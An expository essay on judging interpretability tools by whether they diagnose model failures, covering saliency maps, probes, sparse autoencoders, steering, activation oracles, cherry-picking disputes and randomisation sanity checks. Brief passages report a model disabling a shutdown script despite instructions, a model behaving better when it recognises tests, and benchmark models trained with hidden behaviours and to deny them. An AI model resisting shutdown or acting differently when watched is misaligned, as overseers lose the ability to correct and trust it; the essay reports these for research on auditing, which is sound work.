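# Judging interpretability tools by how well they diagnose model failures

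## What interpretability tools claim to show, and what counts as a diagnosis

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. Developers design a training process that produces a network of up to billions of numbers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that developers rarely understand how these networks work. An interpretability tool is a method that uses a model's inputs, gradients, activations or weights to produce an account of why the model behaves as it does.

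Such accounts matter most when something has gone wrong. A chatbot may hallucinate, confidently stating something false or unsupported, or it may be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A developer can do a good deal to find out why without any special tool, by reading the output, changing the question and asking again. Researchers call this black-box investigation because it uses only inputs and outputs; white-box investigation also uses the model's activations or weights. A tool's uplift is the difference it makes to an investigator's success. If a tool has no uplift, the developer could have found out just as much without it.

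### Activations, gradients and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current methods, describes how each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total. The model uses the final total to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights are set during training and stay the same across prompts.

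A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another moves a little. Let *F* be the model's score for some output, and let *o* be anything that the score depends on, such as a pixel, an activation or a weight. For a small change Δ in *o*,

*F*(*o* + Δ) − *F*(*o*) ≈ ∇*F* · Δ,

where ∇*F* is the gradient. Gradients are cheap, because a single backward pass through the network yields them for a great many components at once. They are also local. The slope under a walker's feet gives no warning of a cliff fifty metres on, and a component with a steep gradient may turn out not to matter, because later layers can cancel its effect.

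A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations. The link between a feature and its concept is the researchers' interpretation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole analysis on features and still calls the notion fuzzy.

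### What each family of tools produces

We can compare the tools on one small failure. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input to which the output is said to be most sensitive. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output score with respect to each pixel or word and colours the input accordingly. A refinement called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so that the contributions sum to the total change in the score. For the question above, a map might colour the words "paper" and "Karpathy", but it would not show what the model did with them.

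*Feature visualisation* adjusts an artificial input step by step to maximise the activation of a unit inside the network, usually under a constraint that keeps the input looking natural. For an image model, this produces a picture. A simpler, related method collects the real images or passages that activate the unit most, and a person looks for what they have in common. Both methods describe what the unit responds to in general, but the unit may have had no part in the mistake under investigation.

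A *probe* is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to detect a labelled property from a model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train probes that score each token to flag fabricated names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may not use it.

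*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) need no such labels. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Training rewards accurate rewriting with few features, whether or not a person can understand them. In automated interpretation, after training, a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and describes the feature in words. The description's score measures how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a description can score well by naming something that merely tends to accompany whatever the feature responds to.

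*Steering* changes the model, while the other tools only read from it. The researcher picks a vector *v*, perhaps an SAE feature, and replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The output is a change in behaviour. If adding a "citation" direction makes the model produce references in the middle of a recipe, the direction has some causal effect on whether the model produces references, but that alone does not show that it caused any particular bad reference.

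Two newer families of tools produce sentences. One is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from the target model into placeholder positions in a second prompt, which also contains a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. They train the oracle to answer questions about the target's instructions, do yes-or-no classification, and guess the words just before or after the activations. The answers are hard to assess because they are fluent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way they can mislead: the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text alone, which a person with the transcript could also do.

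A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in free text without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first turns an activation *h* into a description, and the second produces a reconstruction *ĥ* from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because both models start on ordinary text summaries and the first is penalised for drifting far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs confabulate, making false statements even about the text the target model was reading. Šekrst and Geld argue further that a description can identify an activation without explaining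 what it does. This matters in practice because auditors now commonly use NLAs to examine models before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

### Exemplar and diagnosis

An exemplar is a chosen example in which a tool's output looks meaningful, shown as evidence that the tool works. For the Karpathy answer, a researcher might find an SAE feature whose strongest passages are all bibliographic references and display it lighting up over the false citation. The display could be perfectly accurate. But the feature would presumably light up over a correct citation as well, so it cannot tell the two apart, and it suggests no change that would have prevented the error. (How much such examples are worth is a matter of dispute among researchers.)

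A diagnosis is a claim about what causes a specific failure, and it can be checked because it predicts when the failure occurs or what change removes it. Lindsey and colleagues propose one for this case. They suggest that a group of "can't answer" features pushes the model to decline questions by default, and that a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features suppresses the refusal when the model recognises a name or subject. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to activate the second group, although the model has no reliable memory of his papers, so the model supplies a plausible title instead of declining.

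This account makes predictions that could have proved false. It predicts that the model will decline to answer when the author is obscure, and the model did decline when the researchers asked about Josh Batson, who is one of them. It also predicts that turning the recognition features up on the Batson question will make the model invent a paper, and that turning them down on the Karpathy question will make it refuse. Both happened. The researchers needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and they take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The account is still a diagnosis, though an incomplete one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full diagnosis would need: a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

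The "cause" of a failure can also be in the prompt, inside the model, or in training. For the false citation, the cause in the prompt is a familiar name combined with a demand for a title. Inside the model, it is the recognition features overriding the refusal. In training, it is an objective that encourages plausible guesses. A tool might find one of these causes and miss the others, and each has a different remedy, so a diagnosis has to specify which cause it identifies.

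### Detecting, locating, explaining and repairing

An interpretability tool can detect that a failure is happening, locate the parts of the model involved, explain the cause, or help someone repair it. Each is harder to fake than a good-looking picture, because each has an outcome that can show the tool failed.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) attempt three of the four on invented references. They have language models write references from memory, then check every author list, title, venue, year and identifier against a bibliographic database, searching the web in doubtful cases. To detect errors, they train a separate probe for each of these fields and test it on research topics absent from its training data, where a probe that had only memorised topics would do badly.

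They search the 1,769,472 neurons of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for small sets whose activity correlates with mistakes in a given field. They repeat the selection on random subsamples of the data and keep only the neurons that recur. They then rerun the procedure with shuffled labels to check whether it would still select neurons when the data is noise.

Recurring neurons may not cause the failure. To test whether they do, the repair step multiplies their activations by a factor β, where zero silences a neuron and anything above one amplifies it, and has the model write its references again. As a control, the researchers silence the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Without this control, a change in accuracy might only reflect the general effect of damaging a network.

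Locating the source of a failure does not fully explain it. Suppose that silencing a few dozen neurons does reduce the number of false author names. A developer would then have a partial remedy but would still not know why the model named Karpathy, or why it answered when it could have declined. Usage in the field blurs this distinction, as when Zhang and colleagues call localisation itself "diagnosis". In the stricter sense, a location is a starting point for investigation, and it becomes a diagnosis when it comes with a prediction about when the failure will occur or what will stop it.

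A tool that succeeds at detecting, repairing or explaining a failure may not succeed at the other two. A database lookup detects false references without any access to the model's internals, and letting the model consult real documents can reduce them without revealing why they occur. An interpretability tool used for detection or repair therefore has to outperform these simpler methods, and success at either task does not show that it can explain the failure.

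### Three kinds of failure to test on

Grading an explanation requires knowing at least part of the right answer. The surest way to know it is to use a planted flaw, a fault that testers deliberately train into a model. A model given an unwanted or odd behaviour in this way is called a model organism. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers 56 such language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as sycophantic deference or secret geopolitical loyalties, and is further trained not to confess when asked. They suit an auditing game, in which investigators try to find the planted behaviour without being told what it is. Planted flaws are artificial, though, and one put in by a short, narrow course of training may leave traces that an ordinary flaw does not.

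Failures such as hallucination and sycophancy arise without anyone planting them. They are often easy to verify, for example by checking whether a cited paper exists, but their causes are only partly known. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) identifies one part of the mechanism behind hallucination, the model's recognition of whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. Testers can compare a tool's explanation with this finding, but they can't use it to determine the cause of every false statement, since even two invented citations may have different causes.

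The remaining material is unexpected behaviour found in ordinary use, whose cause nobody knows until experiments establish it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that finds such behaviour and tests for its cause. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigating AI model flags something odd in the responses and then runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments, in which it changes the prompt, samples again and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers. The investigating model's hypothesis was that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error, because they suggest a range that the arithmetic does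 not produce. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared.

An experiment of this kind shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour. The investigator's fuller explanation may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues grade tools only against the measured effects of the edits.

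## The case for and against evidence from chosen examples

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one of its Claude models. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began mentioning the bridge in all its answers. Researchers accept this result but disagree about what it shows about the usefulness of SAEs.

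### The charge of cherry-picking

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wrote down ten predictions about the study a couple of weeks before it appeared. He expected proofs of concept but doubted that Anthropic would, for example, find and remove a harmful behaviour more effectively than existing methods could. In his judgement, the study did the first three things on his list and none of the other seven. He scored it by adding 1 − *p* for each thing it did and subtracting *p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given. A study that does about as well as forecast scores near zero, and this one scored −0.74.

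Casper accepted that the examples were useful for science but argued that they did not show SAEs to be competitive for debugging. The researchers had chosen edits to suit the features the SAE happened to produce, whereas a harder test would start from a list of edits drawn up in advance. They had also not compared the SAE with prompting, fine-tuning or other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He also worried that a field that rewards its best examples will, in the long run, improve its tools' best cases, while safety depends on the average and worst ones.

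Some readers replied that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model, and that few people outside the company could afford to find out. This seems a fair defense of the study as a result about scale, but it does not make the examples evidence that an SAE helps anyone find a fault.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the complaint to a decade of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain models through their internal parts. The essay lists methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Feature visualisation seemed to reveal neurons that detected whiskers, until researchers noticed how many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps did badly in tests that randomised the model. The sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, shared a compelling pattern, but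 it vanished when researchers used a different collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The list ends with SAEs, which Google DeepMind had made a lower priority that March.

The BERT case counts most against exemplars themselves, because the original sentences were genuine. The list as a whole is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also a set of chosen examples and the essay lists no similar disappointments for the approach it recommends instead. That approach studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and the essay's author helped develop it.

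The essay also argues from compression. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, so the explanation must leave out most of the rare cases, where dangerous failures tend to be. This objection applies to short summaries of a whole model, but it applies much less to a diagnosis of one failure, such as the account of the false Karpathy citation, which never had to cover everything else that Claude does.

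### How selection misleads

Some hypothetical numbers show the problem. Suppose that an SAE has a dictionary of 16,384 features, that none of them means anything, and that 1% look coherent by chance. Then

16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 164

features are available to display, and a paper has room for perhaps ten. Now suppose that a second SAE is a good one, with 60% of its features meaningful. Its makers also display ten. The two displays may look equally impressive, so a reader who sees only the displays learns almost nothing about which SAE is better. A random sample of 50 features from each would show the difference at once: about 30 would look coherent in the good dictionary, and probably none or one in the other.

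A stricter standard for calling a feature coherent helps less than one might expect. If only one meaningless feature in 10,000 looked coherent, and the features were independent, the chance of finding at least one that did in a dictionary of 16,384 meaningless features would still be 1 − 0.9999^16,384, or about 81%. The same reasoning applies when researchers choose which neurons, layers, prompts or tasks to write about.

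*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. They found "significant" activity because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested many components of its activations for correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the usual threshold, which about one test in twenty passes by chance alone.

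A standard statistical correction removes that result, but not the paper's harder cases, where the effect is larger than chance. A probe trained on the random BERT's activations predicted sentiment with some success, presumably because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. Researchers need a comparison with a random network to avoid crediting such a result to what a trained model has learned. Several incompatible explanations may also fit a network equally well, and the more candidates a researcher considers, the more likely it is that a spurious one will fit.

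### A chip that engineers already understood

The researcher Zach Furman has pointed out that people in other areas of machine learning can get by with weak statistics because public benchmarks expose their errors. An image classifier that does not work gets a bad score, and people drop it. No benchmark measures whether someone has understood a network, so Furman concludes that interpretability researchers have to ask where they might be fooling themselves and then build the test that would reveal it.

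Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, built such a test for neuroscience. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, from single transistors to running programs, and an earlier project had accurately simulated all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording analysed the chip as if it were a brain, treating three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours".

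They began with lesion experiments, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails without one because it happens to need that operation, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor".

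Other methods went wrong in similar ways. A few transistors switched on and off at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neurons in the visual system might, yet none of the five that Jonas and Kording display has a direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method for inferring which parts influence which others got some connections right but missed an obvious one, from the chip's accumulator back to its registers, during *Pitfall*. A method that summarises the whole chip's activity in a few components recovered the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This result also involved selection, because Jonas and Kording used six components after finding that number gave the most interpretable results.

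The lesion study led to a wrong conclusion although it tested every transistor, not a chosen few, and its evidence was causal. It even supported correct predictions, since disabling the same transistor again would stop the same game. The error was inferring "this part is for the game" from "the game fails without this part", and a test on other games would probably have exposed it. The opposite error can occur in a neural network, because other pathways may take over when a researcher removes a component, making an important component look unimportant.

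Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that their lesions would have been much more informative if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could also have looked for one. But Jonas and Kording use a demanding standard of understanding from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether biologists' methods would let them fix a broken radio, and their results fell well short of it. They recommend trying methods on systems whose workings are known before relying on them elsewhere. Tests with planted flaws apply the same advice to AI models.

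### The defence of looking closely

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and an influential interpretability researcher, thinks that demands for numbers can also mislead researchers. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that a number is most useful when scientists have already narrowed the possibilities to a few hypotheses. For example, a physicist can design a measurement to distinguish general relativity from a specific rival theory. But a physicist in the 1800s could have carefully tested every available hypothesis about why the Sun shines and still missed nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are still working out what the hypotheses are, and that a single number carries too little information to help with that.

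A number can also track the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn complain of papers that define a metric, announce that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with impressive precision. Their example comes from their own team. SAE training usually penalises the total size of the feature activations, so that few features are active at once. For an activation *x* above zero this penalty has a constant slope, which means that it also shrinks the large activations that ought to be left alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a trial of a different penalty,

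(*A*/*B*) tanh(*Bx*).

Its slope is about *A* when *x* is near zero and falls towards zero as *x* grows, so it discourages weak activations and leaves strong ones alone. The new SAEs did very well on the standard measures, preserving more of the model's performance for a given number of active features, often by a wide margin. But the researchers found the features much harder to interpret. Many were active far too often, and no adjustment fixed this.

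This is a good argument for inspecting features, but it gives little support for showing only the best ones. The inspection was useful because it could contradict what the researchers hoped to find, as it did here.

Olah and Jermyn argue that some discoveries are trustworthy even when the discoverer has cherry-picked them. These discoveries have what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern too rich to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, which must therefore reflect something in the object itself. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, it did not matter how many uninteresting specimens he had looked at first. Olah and Jermyn put the weights connecting curve-detecting neurons in an image model in the same class, since these weights clearly form a pattern even though people may disagree about what it means.

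They are saying that the 1% in the earlier arithmetic is sometimes far too high. If noise produced a pattern this rich once in a trillion features, a researcher who searched an entire dictionary of 16,384 features would have less than a two in a hundred million chance of finding one. Where this argument applies, it is a sound answer to the charge of selection, but it is hard to know where it applies because researchers judge richness by eye. Twenty passages that all contain bibliographic references are a much less elaborate pattern than a sheet of cells.

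The structure must also come from the network rather than its input. Olah and Jermyn concede that some saliency maps fail this test, because they look detailed and orderly but get most of that order from the underlying photograph. They say that when two things interact, such as a network and its input, a researcher has to consider each as a possible source of the structure. The same concern applies to language models, since ordinary text is full of structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. A coherent set of passages may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

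### Benchmarks, tasks and room to explore

Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, is sympathetic to the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that its success stories are multiplying fast, even while outsiders dismiss it. In 2026 he replied to Olah and Jermyn. He grants that a young science needs room to explore, but points to theoretical linguistics, where he began his career. Noam Chomsky called his 1995 approach to linguistics a "program", and Potts observes that it is still a program thirty years later. He argues that without benchmarks, prominent groups get attention whatever they do, while an outsider with a strange idea has no quick way to get noticed. He also thinks benchmarks are quick and inexpensive to build. His group built AxBench, which compares ways of steering models, in a few months on very little money,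 and he thinks Anthropic could produce a new benchmark every week.

Potts has a stake in this debate because he co-created a benchmark on which SAEs did poorly, and he admits that benchmarks can lead people to refine old ideas. His point about outsiders still seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection about metrics, since a benchmark that takes few resources to run can measure the wrong thing as easily as one that takes many. The safest benchmarks measure something close to what people want, such as whether an investigator found the planted fault.

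Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar position about its own research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's fuller statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, lists Casper among the outsiders who had made similar arguments earlier. The team had spent much of 2024 optimizing SAEs for how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features. It now thinks this was a tactical mistake, because nobody could say what a somewhat lower error meant. The team learned much more from "proxy tasks", its term for objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. It found SAEs good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but usually worse than simpler methods once researchers knew what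 they were looking for.

In one of the post's examples, researchers diagnosed a failure without any special tool. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Any white-box explanation of the same failure would have to improve on this diagnosis.

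The post recommends about two weeks of free exploration, followed by a search for some task that the new insight makes possible. The test should not be phrased in the tool's own terms. A change in what the model does is stronger evidence than an SAE feature that has some causal effect and appears, from the passages that activate it most, to represent the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers had found such a change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that it could often recognise as tests. When they steered against that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Even this result needs care because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, the steering vector might itself have introduced some of the bad behaviour.

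One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could never have justified their work by its expected applications. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it. But it argues for a different balance, because it thinks the field already favours whatever researchers find most satisfying.

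Even those who defend the goal of full understanding want stronger evidence than chosen examples. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) aims to explain whole networks and calls for stricter measurements along the way. One would replace a model's real activations with activations simulated from the explanations, then check whether the model still works. Every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures Gao can devise. Gao also says that neurons picked at random from his team's specially trained models are much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team has isolated. Displays of chosen examples usually leave out this comparison.

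### What an example can establish

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because they are often defending different kinds of claims. A chosen example can support the claim that something exists. Claude contains features that make it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge when amplified, and this is true however many less interesting features the researchers passed over. Hooke's observation of cells is the same kind of evidence, provided the structure he saw was in the specimen and not produced by the lens.

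A tool's reliability is the proportion of cases in which its account is right, measured over cases that nobody selected for their appeal. Chosen successes cannot establish that proportion, however many there are, because they leave out the failures. The tool's usefulness is its uplift, or how much it improves on an investigation done without it, and an example includes no such investigation for comparison. Researchers need failures that somebody else has picked to learn whether SAEs generally lead people to the cause of a false citation. They also need a second investigator, who has no SAE, to learn whether SAEs do this better than asking the model about a more obscure author.

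## Control tests on saliency maps, attention weights and feature visualisations

A randomised control tests an interpretability tool by replacing the model, its labels or part of the tool with random values and checking whether the tool's output gets worse. If the output is much the same for a network with random weights as for a trained one, it cannot depend on anything the trained network learned. Researchers ran such controls on saliency maps in 2018 and on attention weights in 2019. Both times a popular method did badly, and other researchers then found faults in the control. Researchers scrutinised feature visualisations in a similar way in 2023.

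### Two tests for saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map. If *S*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is a classifier's score for class *c* on an image *x*, the map is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*<sub>c</sub>/∂*x*,

with one value for each pixel. Gradient maps tend to look like speckle, and researchers have devised others that look better. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the gradient travels back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels are coarse grids showing where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score and adds the channels up, leaving a blurry patch over the region that counts. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel.

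*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produced saliency maps much like those of trained networks. Later that year, the team expanded this workshop paper into a study with two tests, which they called sanity checks.

The weight test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. The researchers replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left. For Inception v3, which classifies photographs, this took 17 steps. In another version, they randomise a single layer and leave the rest unchanged.

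The label test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so a handwritten seven may be labelled "two". The network can learn these labels only by memorising them. The researchers trained small networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, while their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

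They scored each comparison in several ways. Rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by importance and measures how well the two orders agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Structural similarity compares the maps patch by patch, and identical maps again score 1. To check these measures, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise and got scores very close to zero.

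Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the network changed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. For example, on an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for a trained network and for one whose weights were all random. A doctor looking at the trained network's map could not have told whether the model worked.

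The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard piece of image processing that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model at all. The results looked strikingly alike. A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose that it slides one 3×3 filter *w* over the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel is then

Σ *a*<sub>k</sub>*w*<sub>k</sub>,

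summed over the nine positions around the pixel, where *a*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the filter's response there is positive and 0 if it is not. In an even patch of sky all nine values of *a* are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Where the sky meets a bird's wing they differ, and the gradient changes. The map therefore picks out the bird's outline even if *w* is random. If the network's answer is "bird", a viewer will easily take that outline for the reason.

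### Disputes about the tests

Two of the replies came from people who had helped to develop methods that did badly. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, defended their method, integrated gradients, against the workshop paper. Integrated gradients multiplies the summed gradient at each pixel by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, usually a black image. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in the handwritten digits of the original test are black, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation of two otherwise unrelated maps close to 1.

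When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, but it settled at about 0.4. Random numbers multiplied by the same digit give almost the same correlation (0.42 on average), because both maps still contain the digit. The original analysis had also discarded the signs of the scores, so it treated evidence for a class the same as evidence against it. When Sundararajan and Taly restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero. This is a good defence of the numbers, but it was never meant to show that the maps are trustworthy, and they concede that people look at the picture and not at the numbers. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, so maps look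 similar to a viewer whatever the model's weights. They also found that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains a digit and nothing else. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, so the two maps can agree without any fault in the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the testers use. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over tasks *t* that could have produced the image:

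Λ(*x*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> [*S*(*x*; *M*<sub>t</sub>) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)] · Pr(*t* | *x*),

where *S* is now the map, *M*<sub>t</sub> a network trained on task *t*, and *M*′ a random network. A method is insensitive to the model only if this difference is near zero.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks on which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group of five classes, which included espresso. A correct map should therefore cover the espresso and leave the baboon blank. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both produced such maps for the trained network, but their maps for a random network covered both halves. So guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. However, they judged the maps by eye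 from displayed examples, which is weaker evidence than a score over many images.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised a more damaging problem, which is that the weight test ranked several methods in roughly the reverse order of an occlusion test. The occlusion test blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Confidence should fall quickly if the map has found the regions that the network uses. Several of the researchers had invented one of the methods tested, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among the inputs by passing shares of it back through the layers. Over 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the occlusion test.

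Part of the explanation is in the formula for structural similarity. For matching patches *A* and *B* of two maps, it is

[(2μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> + *C*₁) / (μ<sub>A</sub>² + μ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*₁)] × [(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*₂) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*₂)],

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ<sub>AB</sub> the covariance of the two patches, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ small constants. If the patches have equal means and variances and we ignore the constants, the whole expression reduces to the correlation between them. Two sheets of unrelated noise have a correlation of zero, which is the best possible result on a test that rewards change. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps have an advantage that owes nothing to their accuracy.

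Randomising a network from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, so an accurate map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a faithful map should hardly have changed. They conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, but should not use it to rank the methods that do.

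Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. One revision averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods did worse as a result, and the largest gap between methods narrowed a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other revision drops the comparison of maps. It calculates the entropy ξ of each map, a measure of how disordered its values are, and scores the method by

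*q* = (ξ<sub>random</sub> − ξ<sub>trained</sub>) / ξ<sub>trained</sub>,

on the reasoning that a map of a fully random network should be more disordered. This version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result.

The revised tests are only somewhat better. Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of each version from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the revisions between 0.53 and 0.74. The researchers also tested a method that assigns importance at random, which should rank last. In some settings the entropy test ranked Grad-CAM slightly below it. The explanations from all the real methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so they all pass if any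 change counts as a pass.

### What a pass is worth

The X-ray result still holds. A viewer could not distinguish the map of a working model from the map of a random one, and a better similarity score would not have changed that. But the ranking no longer holds, and passing the test does not show that a method is sound.

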